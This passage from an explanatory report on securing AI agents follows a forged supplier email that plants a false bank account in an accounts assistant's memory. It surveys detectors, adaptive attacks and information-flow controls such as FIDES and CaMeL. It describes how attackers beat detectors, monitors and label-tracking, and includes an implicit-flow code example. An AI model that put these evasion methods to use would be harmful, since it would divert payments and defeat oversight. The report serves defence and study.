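The RAG LLM Judge, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, also let the memo through every time, and a 7-billion-parameter replacement did no better. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each flagged the memo in all 50 trials and flagged none of the harmless documents. This suggests that a strong model can recognise this kind of attack. But all 50 trials used the same memo, there were only ten different harmless documents, and Leong did not run the large judges inside an agent.

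If the small judge timed out or gave an unreadable answer, the program treated the document as safe. An attacker who can make a judge like this time out can get a malicious document through even if the judge would otherwise have flagged it. A reviewer should check for this setting in any product.

Memory Sandbox takes away the tool that the attack needs instead of detecting the attack, which is why its result was so different. But in a separate test, some models got around it by finding the malicious document in the collection again. Mistral Large 3 did so and sent the email in 39 of 40 runs.

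None of these defences checked text when the agent saved it to memory. A check at that point can use the whole email and its sender, but not the future request that will bring the note back. A check at retrieval can compare the note with the new request and with other notes, but by then a memory program may have reduced the email to "Marlow Paper's account number is...", with no record of who said so.

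### Comparing memories with one another

A-MemGuard (Wei and colleagues, 2025) works at retrieval. As *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) describes it, the defence has the agent reason from each retrieved memory separately. It then measures how far each line of reasoning departs from the rest and removes the memories behind the outliers. It also stores a "lesson" about each failure to guide the agent later. Lin and colleagues call this design more "memory-native" than other retrieval-stage defences.

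This is an advantage against the Marlow email, because A-MemGuard doesn't rely on suspicious wording. If the assistant retrieves five old notes with Marlow's real account number and one with the false number, the false one stands out.

However, the comparison needs several notes. *MemForm* (2026) tested an adapted version of A-MemGuard that skips the check when the agent retrieves only one record, because the check is then undefined. If Marlow is a new supplier, the false number could be the only one in the notes.

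An attacker's entries can also become the majority. According to *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026), which proposes a rival defence, A-MemGuard works against attacks that plant a few entries but fails when an attack floods the memory with entries that agree with one another. The accounts assistant could add more such entries itself by logging its own payments to the false account.

A genuine change of bank details would cause the opposite problem, because Marlow's correct new number would at first be the outlier.

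### What a calibrated judge guarantees

*MemShield* (Deshmukh, Das and Kiran, 2026) combines two detectors that act at retrieval. The first checks whether the retrieved entries were written close together in time, come from the same writer and share a context tag, but ignores their content. In one example, three of four retrieved entries came from one writer within four seconds, so the detector flagged the group. If this detector finds nothing, a language model scores each entry, and MemShield flags the group if the highest score is above a threshold.

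The threshold comes from conformal calibration, a statistical method that limits the false-positive rate without assuming a particular distribution of scores. Suppose the developer scores 30 groups of harmless memories and sets the threshold at the highest score. If the next harmless group comes from the same source as those 30, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 31, so the chance that it scores highest and causes a false alarm is at most 1 in 31, or about 3%.

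The general bound that Deshmukh and colleagues state is

$$P(\text{judge flags the group} \mid \text{group is harmless}) \le \alpha + \frac{1}{N+1}$$

where $N$ is the number of calibration groups and $\alpha$ is the error rate the developer is aiming for. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $N = 30$, the bound is 8.2%. It is also an average over the calibration sets that the developer might have drawn, so a firm with an unlucky set of 30 can have more false alarms than this.

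This mathematical guarantee limits false alarms but doesn't limit missed attacks. With Mistral-7B as the judge, so many harmless entries scored close to the maximum that calibration set the threshold at 1.0. The judge then flagged nothing, so it stayed within its bound on false alarms but caught 0% of the attacks. Across the four models tested, the judge alone caught 38% of attacks on average, while the first detector alone caught 99%.

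MemShield as a whole flagged 9.6% of harmless groups, because its first detector adds false alarms that the bound on the judge doesn't cover. Almost one in ten harmless retrievals would cause an alarm, which is a lot for an assistant that reads its notes all day.

A developer could try to bound missed attacks in the same way, by calibrating on 30 known attacks. The bound would hold if the next attack came from the same source as those 30. This assumption is called exchangeability, and it means that shuffling the old and new examples together would not change the probabilities. An attacker has good reason to violate it by writing an email unlike the known attacks. The bound on false alarms is safer because the attacker doesn't write the firm's ordinary emails, but it can also fail if the firm's business changes, or if the attacker sends odd but harmless emails during calibration to push the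 threshold up.

In any case, the Marlow email is outside MemShield's stated scope. MemShield's high detection rate is for coordinated attacks, in which at least two of the retrieved entries are poisoned. With a single false note, there are no other poisoned entries for the first detector to find.

### Watching the agent's actions

The last opportunity to detect an attack is when the agent acts. A second paper by Leong, *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026), studied detectors that see only the sequence of tool calls. They look for a trajectory signature, in which the agent reads from memory and then sends something out. If the attacker's address is stored only in memory, and the agent can reach memory only through a logged tool, a successful attack has to leave this signature. All 289 successful attacks that met those conditions left it.

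But harmless work leaves the same signature. The accounts assistant, for example, reads Marlow's account number from its notes before every genuine payment. Leong found false-positive rates between 24.7% and 57.6% on harmless runs. Even if 1% of runs were attacks, at most 3.85% of alarms would be real. At the earlier rate of 100 in a million, about 0.04% would be real.

Checking the recipient produces many false alarms. A rule against outside recipients flagged all 129 legitimate business emails to people outside the organisation, and the rule and the signature combined still flagged 45%.

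The signature also disappears if the surrounding program inserts memories into the model's input without a logged call. In one comparison, the detector flagged 39 of 39 attacks when the model had to call a memory tool and 0 of 57 when the program supplied the text. Hermes also has the program supply the text, loading its memory at the start of every session. An operator can fix this by logging the program's own retrievals, which Leong says existing monitoring tools can do, but the false alarms would remain.

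Leong had recommended the signature as a first filter but withdrew the recommendation in the revised paper. A classifier built on the tool calls had scored 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But it was distinguishing successful attacks from failed ones, and the data contained no ordinary sessions. A reviewer who sees a score like this should check what the harmless examples were.

### The cost when nobody is attacking

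Most of an agent's work involves no attack, so a detector's everyday drawback is its effect on harmless text. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) measured this effect for four simple defences. It used five long conversations from a public dataset, with 750 messages and 255 questions, and repeated every condition three times.

A list of eight injection patterns produced no false alarms, but that is easy with such a short list, and the Marlow email would not have matched it either. A check that blocked anything not written by the user also produced no false alarms, but only because the data didn't record where messages came from, so the check treated them all as the user's.

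The third defence had a language model examine each message, with the speaker's name, before the memory program extracted facts from it. It blocked three harmless messages out of 750 (0.4%), the same three in every repetition. The fourth had the model judge each memory at retrieval, without the original message or the user's question. It dropped 2.2% of the memories it judged, more than five times the rate of the third defence. The two defences used different instructions as well as different inputs, so the stage at which they acted may not fully explain the difference in rates.

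A rate of 2.2% per memory also understates how often users are affected, because the agent retrieved ten memories for each question. If the errors were independent, about 20% of questions would lose at least one memory. The actual figure was 14.9%, because the judge tended to drop the same memories repeatedly. The reviewer therefore needs to know whether a developer's false-positive rate is per memory, per request or per session.

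Despite this, Bhowmik found no detectable loss of accuracy. Accuracy was 0.6 percentage points higher with the retrieval judge, with a 95% interval from −2.6 to +3.8. In a review of 50 dropped memories, only two drops were justified. Of the others, 26 removed something relevant to the question, but only three of those turned a correct answer into a wrong one. Often, the remaining memories were enough. An accounts assistant may not have other memories to rely on. If the detector drops the only note with Marlow's correct account number, the assistant can't pay the invoice.

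Running all four defences used only 4.5% more tokens. Other detectors have interfered much more with ordinary work. Bhowmik cites a result from AgentDojo, a test set for prompt injection, in which a detector's false alarms cut the share of harmless tasks GPT-4o completed from 69.0% to 41.5%.

An earlier version of *The Price of Safety* reported that the retrieval judge reduced accuracy by 4.4 points. But the agent had answered questions with one model when the defence was on and a different one when it was off. Switching models accounted for 2.9 of the 4.4 points, and the remaining 1.5 were too few to distinguish from chance.

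## Testing a detector against an attacker who adapts

Most of the error rates in the previous section were measured on attacks that researchers had chosen before the test began. An adaptive attacker knows the defence, sees which emails fail and changes the next one until one works. A detector's score on a fixed set is weak evidence of how it would perform against this attacker, because the set doesn't contain the emails the attacker would write after studying the detector.

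*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports how Gemini 2.5, which Google DeepMind had trained to ignore injected instructions, performed against reused and newly developed attacks. The researchers first reused 1,799 prompts with attacks developed against Gemini 2.0. These had worked 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 but worked 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. The researchers then let their attack programs develop new attacks against Gemini 2.5. In one test, where the attacker tried to extract a passport number through a calendar event, the best program succeeded 94.6% of the time.

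The gap isn't due only to adaptation, because the 1,799 prompts covered other tools and kinds of data. The best program also did less well through email, at 53.6%. But Shi and colleagues write that without the second test they would have overestimated the model's robustness.

Adaptive attacks don't always do better than old ones. Shi and colleagues tried three attack programs against eight defences on Gemini 2.0, and the old attacks beat the adaptive ones in 8 of the 24 combinations. They suspect that some defences give an attack program poor feedback without being any stronger. A reviewer should therefore ask for both kinds of test and judge the defence by whichever attack succeeds more often.

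### Twelve defences under attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences this way. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. For each defence, they chose the automated attack they thought most likely to beat it. They also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants.

| Kind of defence | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
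|---|---|
| Extra instructions or markers in the prompt | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching: above 95%; RPO: 98% |
| Training the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers: 100%; StruQ: every case tested; MetaSecAlign: 96% |
| A separate detector | Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard and Model Armor: above 90%; PIGuard: 71% |
| A hidden test that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about | Data Sentinel: every case tested; MELON: 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

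On a fixed set of attacks, the success rate had been as low as 1% for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% for MetaSecAlign.

The attack program could see each detector's confidence score after every attempt. A thief who emails the accounts assistant can't see the firm's scores, but can buy or download the same detector and practise on it. The human competitors had less feedback and still produced hundreds of successful attacks on the detectors. On a subset of tasks that both faced, the program succeeded 69% of the time and the humans 100%. The human figure counts a task as solved if any participant solved it, so it doesn't measure how often a typical participant would succeed.

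Many of the successful texts looked like ordinary office notes. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the detectors could not flag them without also flagging many more harmless texts.

The percentages come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the defences. RPO and Circuit Breakers, for example, guard against jailbreaks, in which the attacker is the user, trying to get forbidden material. The study is strong evidence against trusting a detector's published score. But it didn't test memory, or any defence that restricts what an agent can do with untrusted data, so it isn't evidence against a prevention guarantee.

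### A longer test with a narrower goal

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) tested defences against a persistent attacker. The researchers put three secrets, including a database access code, in the standing instructions of a chatbot running Gemini 2.5 Pro. A second copy of Gemini tried to extract them, sending ten messages per round and learning from the replies. The researchers ran more than 20,000 attacks on nine configurations, including one with no defence.

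After 25 rounds, most of the defences looked good. One that repeated the security rules at the start and end of the instructions had a leak rate of 0.4%, and the worst leak was a fragment of the instructions. In round 277 it leaked nearly all of them. The other defences that relied on the model, and a screen on incoming messages, also failed within 300 rounds. Leak scores stayed near zero for many rounds and then jumped to 0.9 or more out of 1, so a long run of low scores did not indicate that a defence would last.

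An output filter did prevent leaks in testing, using ordinary code to block any reply that contained text from the standing instructions. The researchers ran it alone and with all the other defences, and recorded no leaks in 15,000 attacks.

That result is limited because the scoring program, like the filter, looked for exact matches. If the model had encoded a secret, both would have missed it, a gap that Deep and colleagues acknowledge. The zero shows that no attacker got the filter to stop applying its rule, which is useful, but secrets could still have leaked undetected.

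The goal was also unusually easy to filter for, because the defender had a short list of strings that must never appear. Nobody can list every false account number in advance, so the closest equivalent for the accounts assistant is the finance manager's list of approved payees.

One result conflicts with the paper's claim that every defence relying on the model eventually broke. With all the defences on except the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but the worst scored only 0.10. Leaking a single secret scored 0.30, so by the paper's own scoring no secret leaked. Six of the seven researchers work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing, and the paper recommends its product.

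To test the accounts assistant's detector, a reviewer could give testers its full design and a copy to practise on, and let them keep going well past the first few dozen rounds. Some of the testers should be people. Someone should also check the scoring by hand, as Nasr and colleagues did, because an attack can fool an automated grader as well as a detector. The detector has failed if the testers get the false account number into a payment, but if they don't, the reviewer has learned only that these testers failed with this much effort.

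### What developers publish about their newest models

Developers now publish how well their models resist injection without a separate detector, and these figures have improved quickly. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results from an indirect injection test that gives the attacker up to 15 attempts. The attacker succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases, against Meta's Muse Spark in 16.5% and against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 20.0%. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Opus 5 also resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios, though that result is still compatible with a true attack success rate of about 2%.

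OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 99.79% robustness against indirect injection, up from 96.23%. This is an average per query, so about one malicious query in 480 still worked. The figure isn't comparable with the 2.0% for Opus 5, which comes from a different test that allows 15 attempts. OpenAI also trained Astra against its automated attacker, GPT-Red, and used GPT-Red evaluations for this measurement. Shi and colleagues warn about a similar overlap in their own work, where the same attack programs appeared in training and testing. Such overlap makes protection against other kinds of attack hard to quantify.

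Some results give success rates for both a single attempt and repeated attempts, so we can check the formula $1-(1-m)^n$ from the previous section. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat. The last column shows what the formula predicts if attempts are independent.

| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Prediction |
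|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Nearly 100% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan test | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan test | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

Retrying helps the attacker a great deal, but less than it would if the attempts were independent, probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. The setting also makes a big difference. In a restricted coding environment, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts.

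An attacker who can try repeatedly may also succeed even when the success rate per attempt is low. In an earlier browser test, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per environment and reported that 1.4% of attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards. That rate could mean one or two successes in every environment, or dozens in one environment and none elsewhere. A firm that runs the assistant in only one environment needs to know how the successes were distributed.

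OpenAI defines indirect attacks as malicious instructions in third-party content, so its figure for them doesn't cover the Marlow email, which contains no such instructions. A reviewer can still reasonably prefer a model with better figures.

### How similar harmless and poisoned text can be

Better training can't remove every error, because some poisoned text looks just like harmless text. The size of this problem depends on the total variation distance between the two kinds. Let $P(A)$ be the probability that a harmless text belongs to some set $A$, and $Q(A)$ the probability that a poisoned one does. The distance is the largest gap between these probabilities for any set:

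$$d(P,Q) = \max_A |Q(A) - P(A)| = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |Q(x) - P(x)|$$

It is 0 if the two kinds of text have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap.

A detector in effect chooses a set $A$ of texts to flag. Its false-positive rate is $F = P(A)$ and its miss rate is $M = 1 - Q(A)$. Adding them gives

$$F + M = 1 - \big(Q(A) - P(A)\big) \ge 1 - d(P,Q)$$

This limit applies to every detector that sees only the text, however large its model. A detector that makes random choices can't do better, because its error rates are averages of the error rates of deterministic detectors.

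Suppose the distance is 0.1 and the firm tolerates false alarms on 1% of harmless texts. Then $M \ge 1 - 0.1 - 0.01 = 0.89$, so the detector misses at least 89% of poisoned texts. If the distance is 0, it misses at least 99%, which is no better than flagging 1% of all texts at random.

The same inequality explains how a detector can score well in a test and then fail. A detector can catch 95% of poisoned texts with 1% false alarms only if the distance is at least 0.94, so the attacks in a test with that result must have been very unlike the harmless examples. An attacker who imitates harmless text reduces the distance, and the test score no longer applies.

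To write the Marlow email, the attacker can copy a genuine notice and change only the account number. The email is then wrong only because Marlow doesn't own that account, and nothing in the text shows who does. A detector that reads only the email is therefore close to the case where the distance is 0.

This assumes that the detector has no record of the account number. If a thief uses the same account for many frauds, a list of known fraudulent accounts will catch it. Marlow's payment history, the sender's real address or a phone call to Marlow can also provide information that the email lacks. A reviewer should therefore ask what information the detector has besides the text, since a larger model reading the same email would still lack that information.

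### Entries that are harmless alone

Sometimes the missing information is in another memory entry. One email might say that Marlow now bills through a company called Northgate Services, and another, weeks later, might give Northgate's account number. Neither entry changes Marlow's bank details, but an assistant that retrieves both could pay Northgate for Marlow's paper.

In *MemPoison*, Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) built 1,227 test cases and ran them on ten models to compare three kinds of poisoning: a single false entry, several plausible entries that do harm together, and a dormant entry that takes effect only in a certain situation. The table gives the share of answers that matched the attacker's goal.

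| Defence | Single false entry | Harmful together | Dormant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Consistency check when the agent saves an entry | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Language-model judge when the agent saves an entry | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% |
| PromptGuard | 12.6% | 30.4% | 35.1% |
| Weighting sources by reliability at retrieval | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% |
| Several defences combined | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |

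The consistency check stopped about nine in ten attacks that used a single entry, but fewer than six in ten attacks that combined several entries. When the assistant saves the note about Northgate's new role, the account number hasn't arrived yet, so the check has nothing to detect. Blocking every such note would also block genuine news about suppliers.

Weighting sources at retrieval did little against single-entry attacks, but it worked better than any other individual defence in the table against attacks that combine several entries. A combined attack can fail if the search leaves out just one of its entries. In Gao and colleagues' audit of defences that act when the agent saves an entry, 38.6% of the combined attacks got into memory but failed because the agent didn't retrieve every entry. When it did retrieve them all, the attack determined the answer 83.6% of the time.

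Retrieval is also the practical time to look for harmful combinations of notes. A store of 1,000 notes contains 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, far too many to check whenever the assistant saves something. At retrieval, a detector only has to compare the few notes the assistant is about to use.

The case for a blind spot is weaker for dormant entries. One of Gao and colleagues' examples tells the agent to send a blind copy of the month-end report to an outside address. The harm comes later, but a careful reader could object to the instruction when it arrives. The language-model judge reduced attack success on dormant entries from 76.7% to 19.2%.

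The combined defences cut the attacks' overall success rate from 62.6% to 10.7% and barely affected ordinary tasks. This is encouraging, but the result comes from a fixed set of cases, and nobody in the study rewrote the attacks to get past the defences.

### Filters that are faster than the model

A filter can also fail when the text contains all the necessary information, because analysing it can take more computing time than the filter is allowed. Firms usually want a filter to use much less computing time than the model it protects. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that this difference can be enough to defeat the filter.

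Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. In the standard version, the solver must compute

$$r^{2^t} \bmod n$$

where $n$ is the product of two large primes. Whoever made the puzzle knows the primes and can take a shortcut. Everyone else, cryptographers believe, has to square $r$ repeatedly, $t$ times in a row, and extra computers don't help.

The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist and that the source of harmless prompts has enough variety. Under these assumptions, there is a language model and an attacker, about as fast as that source, whose prompts can make the model produce harmful output. No filter that runs significantly faster than the model can distinguish these prompts from the harmless ones. The model has time to solve the puzzle that hides the malicious request, but the filter does not.

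Total variation distance doesn't capture this limit because it ignores how long a detector takes to run. The distributions of the two kinds of prompt may be far apart even when no fast filter can distinguish them.

Ball and colleagues built the model in their proof to look for hidden puzzles and follow what it finds. They don't show that Claude, GPT or any other existing model does this. The theorem therefore rules out a fast filter that is guaranteed to protect every possible model, but it gives no miss rate for any current product. It also doesn't cover a filter that takes as long to run as the model. The paper's other theorems cover more powerful filters, but they assume that the model cooperates with the attacker through cryptographic keys.

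Ball and colleagues accept that the model is contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses have sometimes become real. They cite the 2016 theft of more than $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum contracts that had once seemed purely theoretical. Their argument is a reason to distrust claims that a small filter can guarantee safety for any model. However, the attacks by Nasr and colleagues showed that current filters fail for simpler reasons.

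Ball and colleagues also prove a limit on filters that check a model's output, but it applies only when harm is hard to recognise. It is easy to check whether an account number is on the finance manager's list, so the limit does not apply to a payment rule based on that list.

### What detectors are good for

A firm still has reason to keep its detector on, because most attackers won't study one small firm's defences. They send the same text to thousands of targets, and Nasr and colleagues agree that detectors can block some of these unsophisticated attacks. Training has similarly helped Gemini 2.5 resist recycled attacks.

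Defences can also make a determined attacker work harder. Shi and colleagues combined Gemini 2.5's training with a warning, placed after the untrusted text, not to reveal private information. The attack's success rate in the calendar test fell from 94.6% to 6.2%. Deep and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6, with no added defence, took 300 rounds to reach its worst leak, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each took 10.

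But an attack that takes more work can still be cheap. Shi and colleagues' attack programs produced a highly successful attack on an undefended Gemini 2.0 for less than $10. Even if a defence raised that cost a hundredfold, a thief who expected to divert a large invoice payment might still pay it.

Detectors are also useful for investigation. If a detector has an independent 5% chance of missing each attempt, an attacker will set off 19 alarms on average before getting through. The finance manager could notice the pattern, phone Marlow and stop the payment. This works only if the attacker hasn't already practised on another copy of the detector and someone reads the alarms, which is hard when most of them are false.

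The false account number can sit in the notes for weeks before anyone uses it, so even a late alarm may come in time. The firm can then look for everything else the same sender got the assistant to save, if the notes still record where each entry came from.

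## Checking a rule that blocks actions based on untrusted text

A detector that reads only the Marlow email can't determine who owns the account in it, but a rule can block the payment without that information. The assistant's software can label the account number "untrusted" because it arrived in an email from outside the firm, copy that label to the note and then to the payment request, and refuse the payment if the request's label is still "untrusted".

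Security engineers call this information-flow control, and it is much older than language models. Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) gave every piece of data a security class and ordered the classes to determine where data may go. Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977) used such an order to protect trustworthiness instead of secrecy, by preventing less trusted data from altering more trusted data.

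### Combining labels

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply these ideas to agents. The simplest version has two labels, $T$ for trusted and $U$ for untrusted. The symbol $\sqcup$, read "join", picks the less trusted of two labels:

$$T \sqcup T = T, \qquad T \sqcup U = U \sqcup U = U$$

When the software computes $y$ from inputs $x_1, \ldots, x_n$, the result gets the join of their labels:

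$$\ell(y) = \ell(x_1) \sqcup \cdots \sqcup \ell(x_n)$$

The gate then allows a consequential action $a$ with arguments $v_1, \ldots, v_k$ only if

$$\ell(a) \sqcup \ell(v_1) \sqcup \cdots \sqcup \ell(v_k) = T$$

Here $\ell(a)$ is the label of the decision to call the tool. Because the rule includes this label, the gate also blocks a second payment of an invoice when the model decided to pay after reading a false claim in an email that the invoice was unpaid.

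Software can't tell exactly which words in a model's input led to which words in its output. It therefore labels the output as if it depended on the whole input. For the Marlow fraud, this works as follows:

1. The assistant reads the email, and the mail tool labels the text $U$.
2. The model writes a note containing the account number. The email was in its input, so the software labels the note $U$ and stores the label with it.
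3. Three weeks later, the user asks the assistant to pay Marlow. The request is $T$, but the note that the assistant retrieves is $U$.
4. The model requests a payment. Its input contained both, so the request gets $T \sqcup U = U$.
5. The gate refuses, unless the finance manager endorses the number.

Making the email more persuasive does not get it past the gate, because the rule does not depend on the wording. But the gate also blocks a genuine change of bank details until someone endorses it. And if the label is lost in step 2, when the model rewrites the email as a note, the gate does not trigger.

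Labels can hold more detail than $T$ or $U$. An integrity label can list everyone who might have influenced a text. If Ann and Bob could have written one note, and Bob and Carol another, a summary of both gets the label {Ann, Bob, Carol}. Labels for secrets list permitted readers, and a summary keeps only the readers permitted for both notes. If the names in this example were readers, only Bob could see the summary.

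### Labelling the whole session

The simplest way to apply the rule is to keep one label for the entire session. Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026), in *Trojan Hippo Bench*, call their version the "provable policy". It has four rules:

- A session becomes untrusted when the agent uses a tool that reads outside content, or retrieves a memory labelled untrusted.
- It then stays untrusted until it ends.
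- Every memory written during a session gets the session's current label.
- The software blocks every tool that sends data out of the system while the session is untrusted.

(In their notation $T$ stands for "tainted", the opposite of its meaning in the work by Costa and colleagues, so a reviewer comparing the two papers needs to watch the letters.)

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an attacker's text, stored in one session, causes the agent to send an email in a later one. The agent stored the text after reading the attacker's email, so the text is untrusted. It can affect the later session only if the agent retrieves it, and retrieving it makes that session untrusted too. The software then blocks the outgoing email, so the agent cannot have sent it.

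This argument holds whatever the language model does with the attacker's text. It depends on every reading tool setting the label, every write to memory copying it and every sending tool checking it. Das and colleagues exclude agents that save untrusted content in a memory labelled trusted, and covert channels through tool arguments, such as data hidden in the address of a web page that the agent fetches.

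They call the result noninterference, but it is weaker than the property defined earlier, which requires that emails make no difference to actions. Suppose an attacker's email is stored and the assistant retrieves it whenever the user mentions Marlow. Each of those sessions becomes untrusted, and the software blocks payments it would otherwise have allowed. So the attacker can't trigger a payment but may be able to prevent one. Most firms would accept that limitation, as long as the developer doesn't promise more.

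The bigger problem is that ordinary work also makes sessions untrusted. For example, an assistant that reads an invoice in the inbox can't pay it in the same session without human approval.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

An agent can do more if the model that chooses its actions never reads the untrusted text. Simon Willison called this the dual-LLM pattern in 2023. A planning model has the tools and sees only trusted text, while a quarantined model with no tools reads the untrusted text. When a tool returns untrusted text, the software stores it in a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name.

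Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a summary of three emails to be sent to a colleague:

1. The planner asks for the emails. The software stores them and returns the name `emails_0`.
2. The planner asks the quarantined model to summarise `emails_0`. The software stores the result as `summary_0`.
3. The planner sends `summary_0` to the colleague whom the user named.

An instruction hidden in an email could still corrupt the summary or leave it empty, but it can't change the recipient, because the instruction never reaches the planner.

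Costa and colleagues built FIDES, an agent that hides a value in a variable only if showing it would lower the label of the planner's session. The planner can still look inside the variable, but doing so makes its session untrusted. For questions like "does any email ask for a meeting?", FIDES can restrict the quarantined model to answering yes or no. The label records this restriction, and a policy can then allow the answer to influence an action, since a single bit can't carry an injected instruction.

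Debenedetti and colleagues' CaMeL extends the pattern. Its planner writes a program for the task, and an interpreter runs it, tracks labels and checks each tool call against a policy.

This separation alone does not stop the Marlow fraud. When asked to pay Marlow, the planner could look up the account number in the notes, receive the name `account_0` and pass it to the payment tool. The money would go to the attacker even though no one had deceived the planner. The gate must also check the label of the account number. The formal rule in the FIDES paper does this, but Costa and colleagues say that the policies in their evaluation do not check tool arguments. A product could therefore use FIDES and still leave the supplier's account number unprotected, so the reviewer needs to read the policy for the payment tool. A sensible policy would require a trusted account number and allow an untrusted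 payment reference.

Costa and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the designs on AgentDojo, the set of prompt-injection tests mentioned earlier. The table gives the share of ordinary tasks each design completed when there was no attack.

| Design | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Whole session labelled, with policy checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
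| FIDES, with policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The researchers counted 152 successful attacks on the agent without labels and none on either design with policy checks on. AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three successful attacks on FIDES, but the researchers discounted them after inspecting them by hand. With the checks off, 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES, because the planner could read the contents of variables and then continue as normal.

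On average, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than whole-session labelling, and 16 points more when OpenAI's o1 replaced GPT-4o. In the travel tasks, where GPT-4o often mishandled the variables, switching to o1 raised completion from 41% to 68%. Current models would probably do better still, but some tasks will fail with any model. Many of the banking tasks, for example, tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids.

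Newer tests also show that CaMeL leaves many tasks unfinished. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, ran it on the 16 banking tasks, three times each, using GPT-5.2. It completed 32 of 48 runs with policy checks off and 18 of 48 with them on. With so few tasks, the 95% interval around each completion rate extends more than 20 percentage points either way. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed no tasks on AgentDyn, a benchmark of tasks that change as the agent works.

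### When an email affects a decision

If the agent copies an account number from an email into a payment, the information flows explicitly. In an implicit flow, the email affects only which step the agent takes. For example, the planner might use the quarantined model to check whether an email describes Marlow's invoice as overdue, and pay the invoice if the answer is yes. The payment then contains nothing from the email, although the email caused it.

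FIDES's formal guarantee, called explicit secrecy, doesn't cover implicit flows. Costa and colleagues state it for secrets. Let $g$ be the combined effect on stored data of the tool calls that the agent made in some run, and let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be two sets of data that differ only in their secrets. Then the public part of the result must be the same for both:

$$d_1 =_L d_2 \ \Rightarrow\ g(d_1) =_L g(d_2)$$

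The sequence of tool calls, $g$, is the same on both sides, so the guarantee is only that a fixed sequence won't copy secrets into public places. Someone who can see which sequence the agent chose may still learn something from the choice. Similarly, for payments, untrusted text may influence which trusted steps the agent takes. The proof also assumes a deterministic model and excludes side channels such as timing.

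In their section on security guarantees, Costa and colleagues claim only explicit secrecy for FIDES, and say that enforcing noninterference would be too restrictive. Yet Jiang and colleagues credit FIDES with a noninterference theorem, as do Garby and colleagues. A reviewer should read the theorem itself instead of relying on another paper's description of it.

Garby and colleagues criticise FIDES for ignoring flows through the agent's decisions, and for an exception for yes-or-no answers that makes it hard to tell an intended relaxation from a genuine leak. Costa and colleagues acknowledge the first gap, and they did not use the exception in their evaluation. The criticism still matters for an accounts assistant, because one bit is enough to decide whether to pay an invoice twice, even though it can't carry a false account number.

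Tracking implicit flows is harder than it looks. Garby and colleagues show that CaMeL can miss one, using a program that reveals whether a bank balance is above a threshold. Here is the same trick adapted to payments:

```
hold = True
pay = True
if email_says_overdue:
    hold = False
if hold:
    pay = False
if pay:
    send_payment()
```

Suppose the software updates a variable's label only when the program assigns to it. If the email says that the invoice is overdue, `hold` becomes false and untrusted. The program then skips `pay = False`, so `pay` stays true and keeps its original trusted label, and the payment goes through. Otherwise, `pay` becomes false and there is no payment. The email has decided the outcome without changing the label on `pay`. An attacker would still need the planner to write such a program, so this is more a gap in the guarantee than a ready-made attack.

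The usual remedy is to halt the program at `hold = False`, because that line changes a trusted variable based on an untrusted email. Whether the program halts also depends on the email, but this leaks at most one bit per run. According to Garby and colleagues, CaMeL loses this protection because an ordinary loop outside its interpreter retries failed programs. An attacker could use repeated failures to extract a whole secret, one bit at a time.

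### A guarantee for every program

Garby and colleagues propose a small programming language, LLMbda, in which every value has a label and every operation passes labels on. They prove that untrusted inputs can't affect a program's trusted results, except by affecting whether the program finishes. The theorem covers every program in the language, including code that a model writes during the run, and the proof assistant Lean has checked it.

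Since models are random, the theorem compares probabilities. Let $\mu$ and $\nu$ be the distributions of trusted results with two different emails, and let $\mathrm{div}$ be the probability that a run doesn't finish. The total variation distance between them, which the previous section used to compare harmless and poisoned text, satisfies

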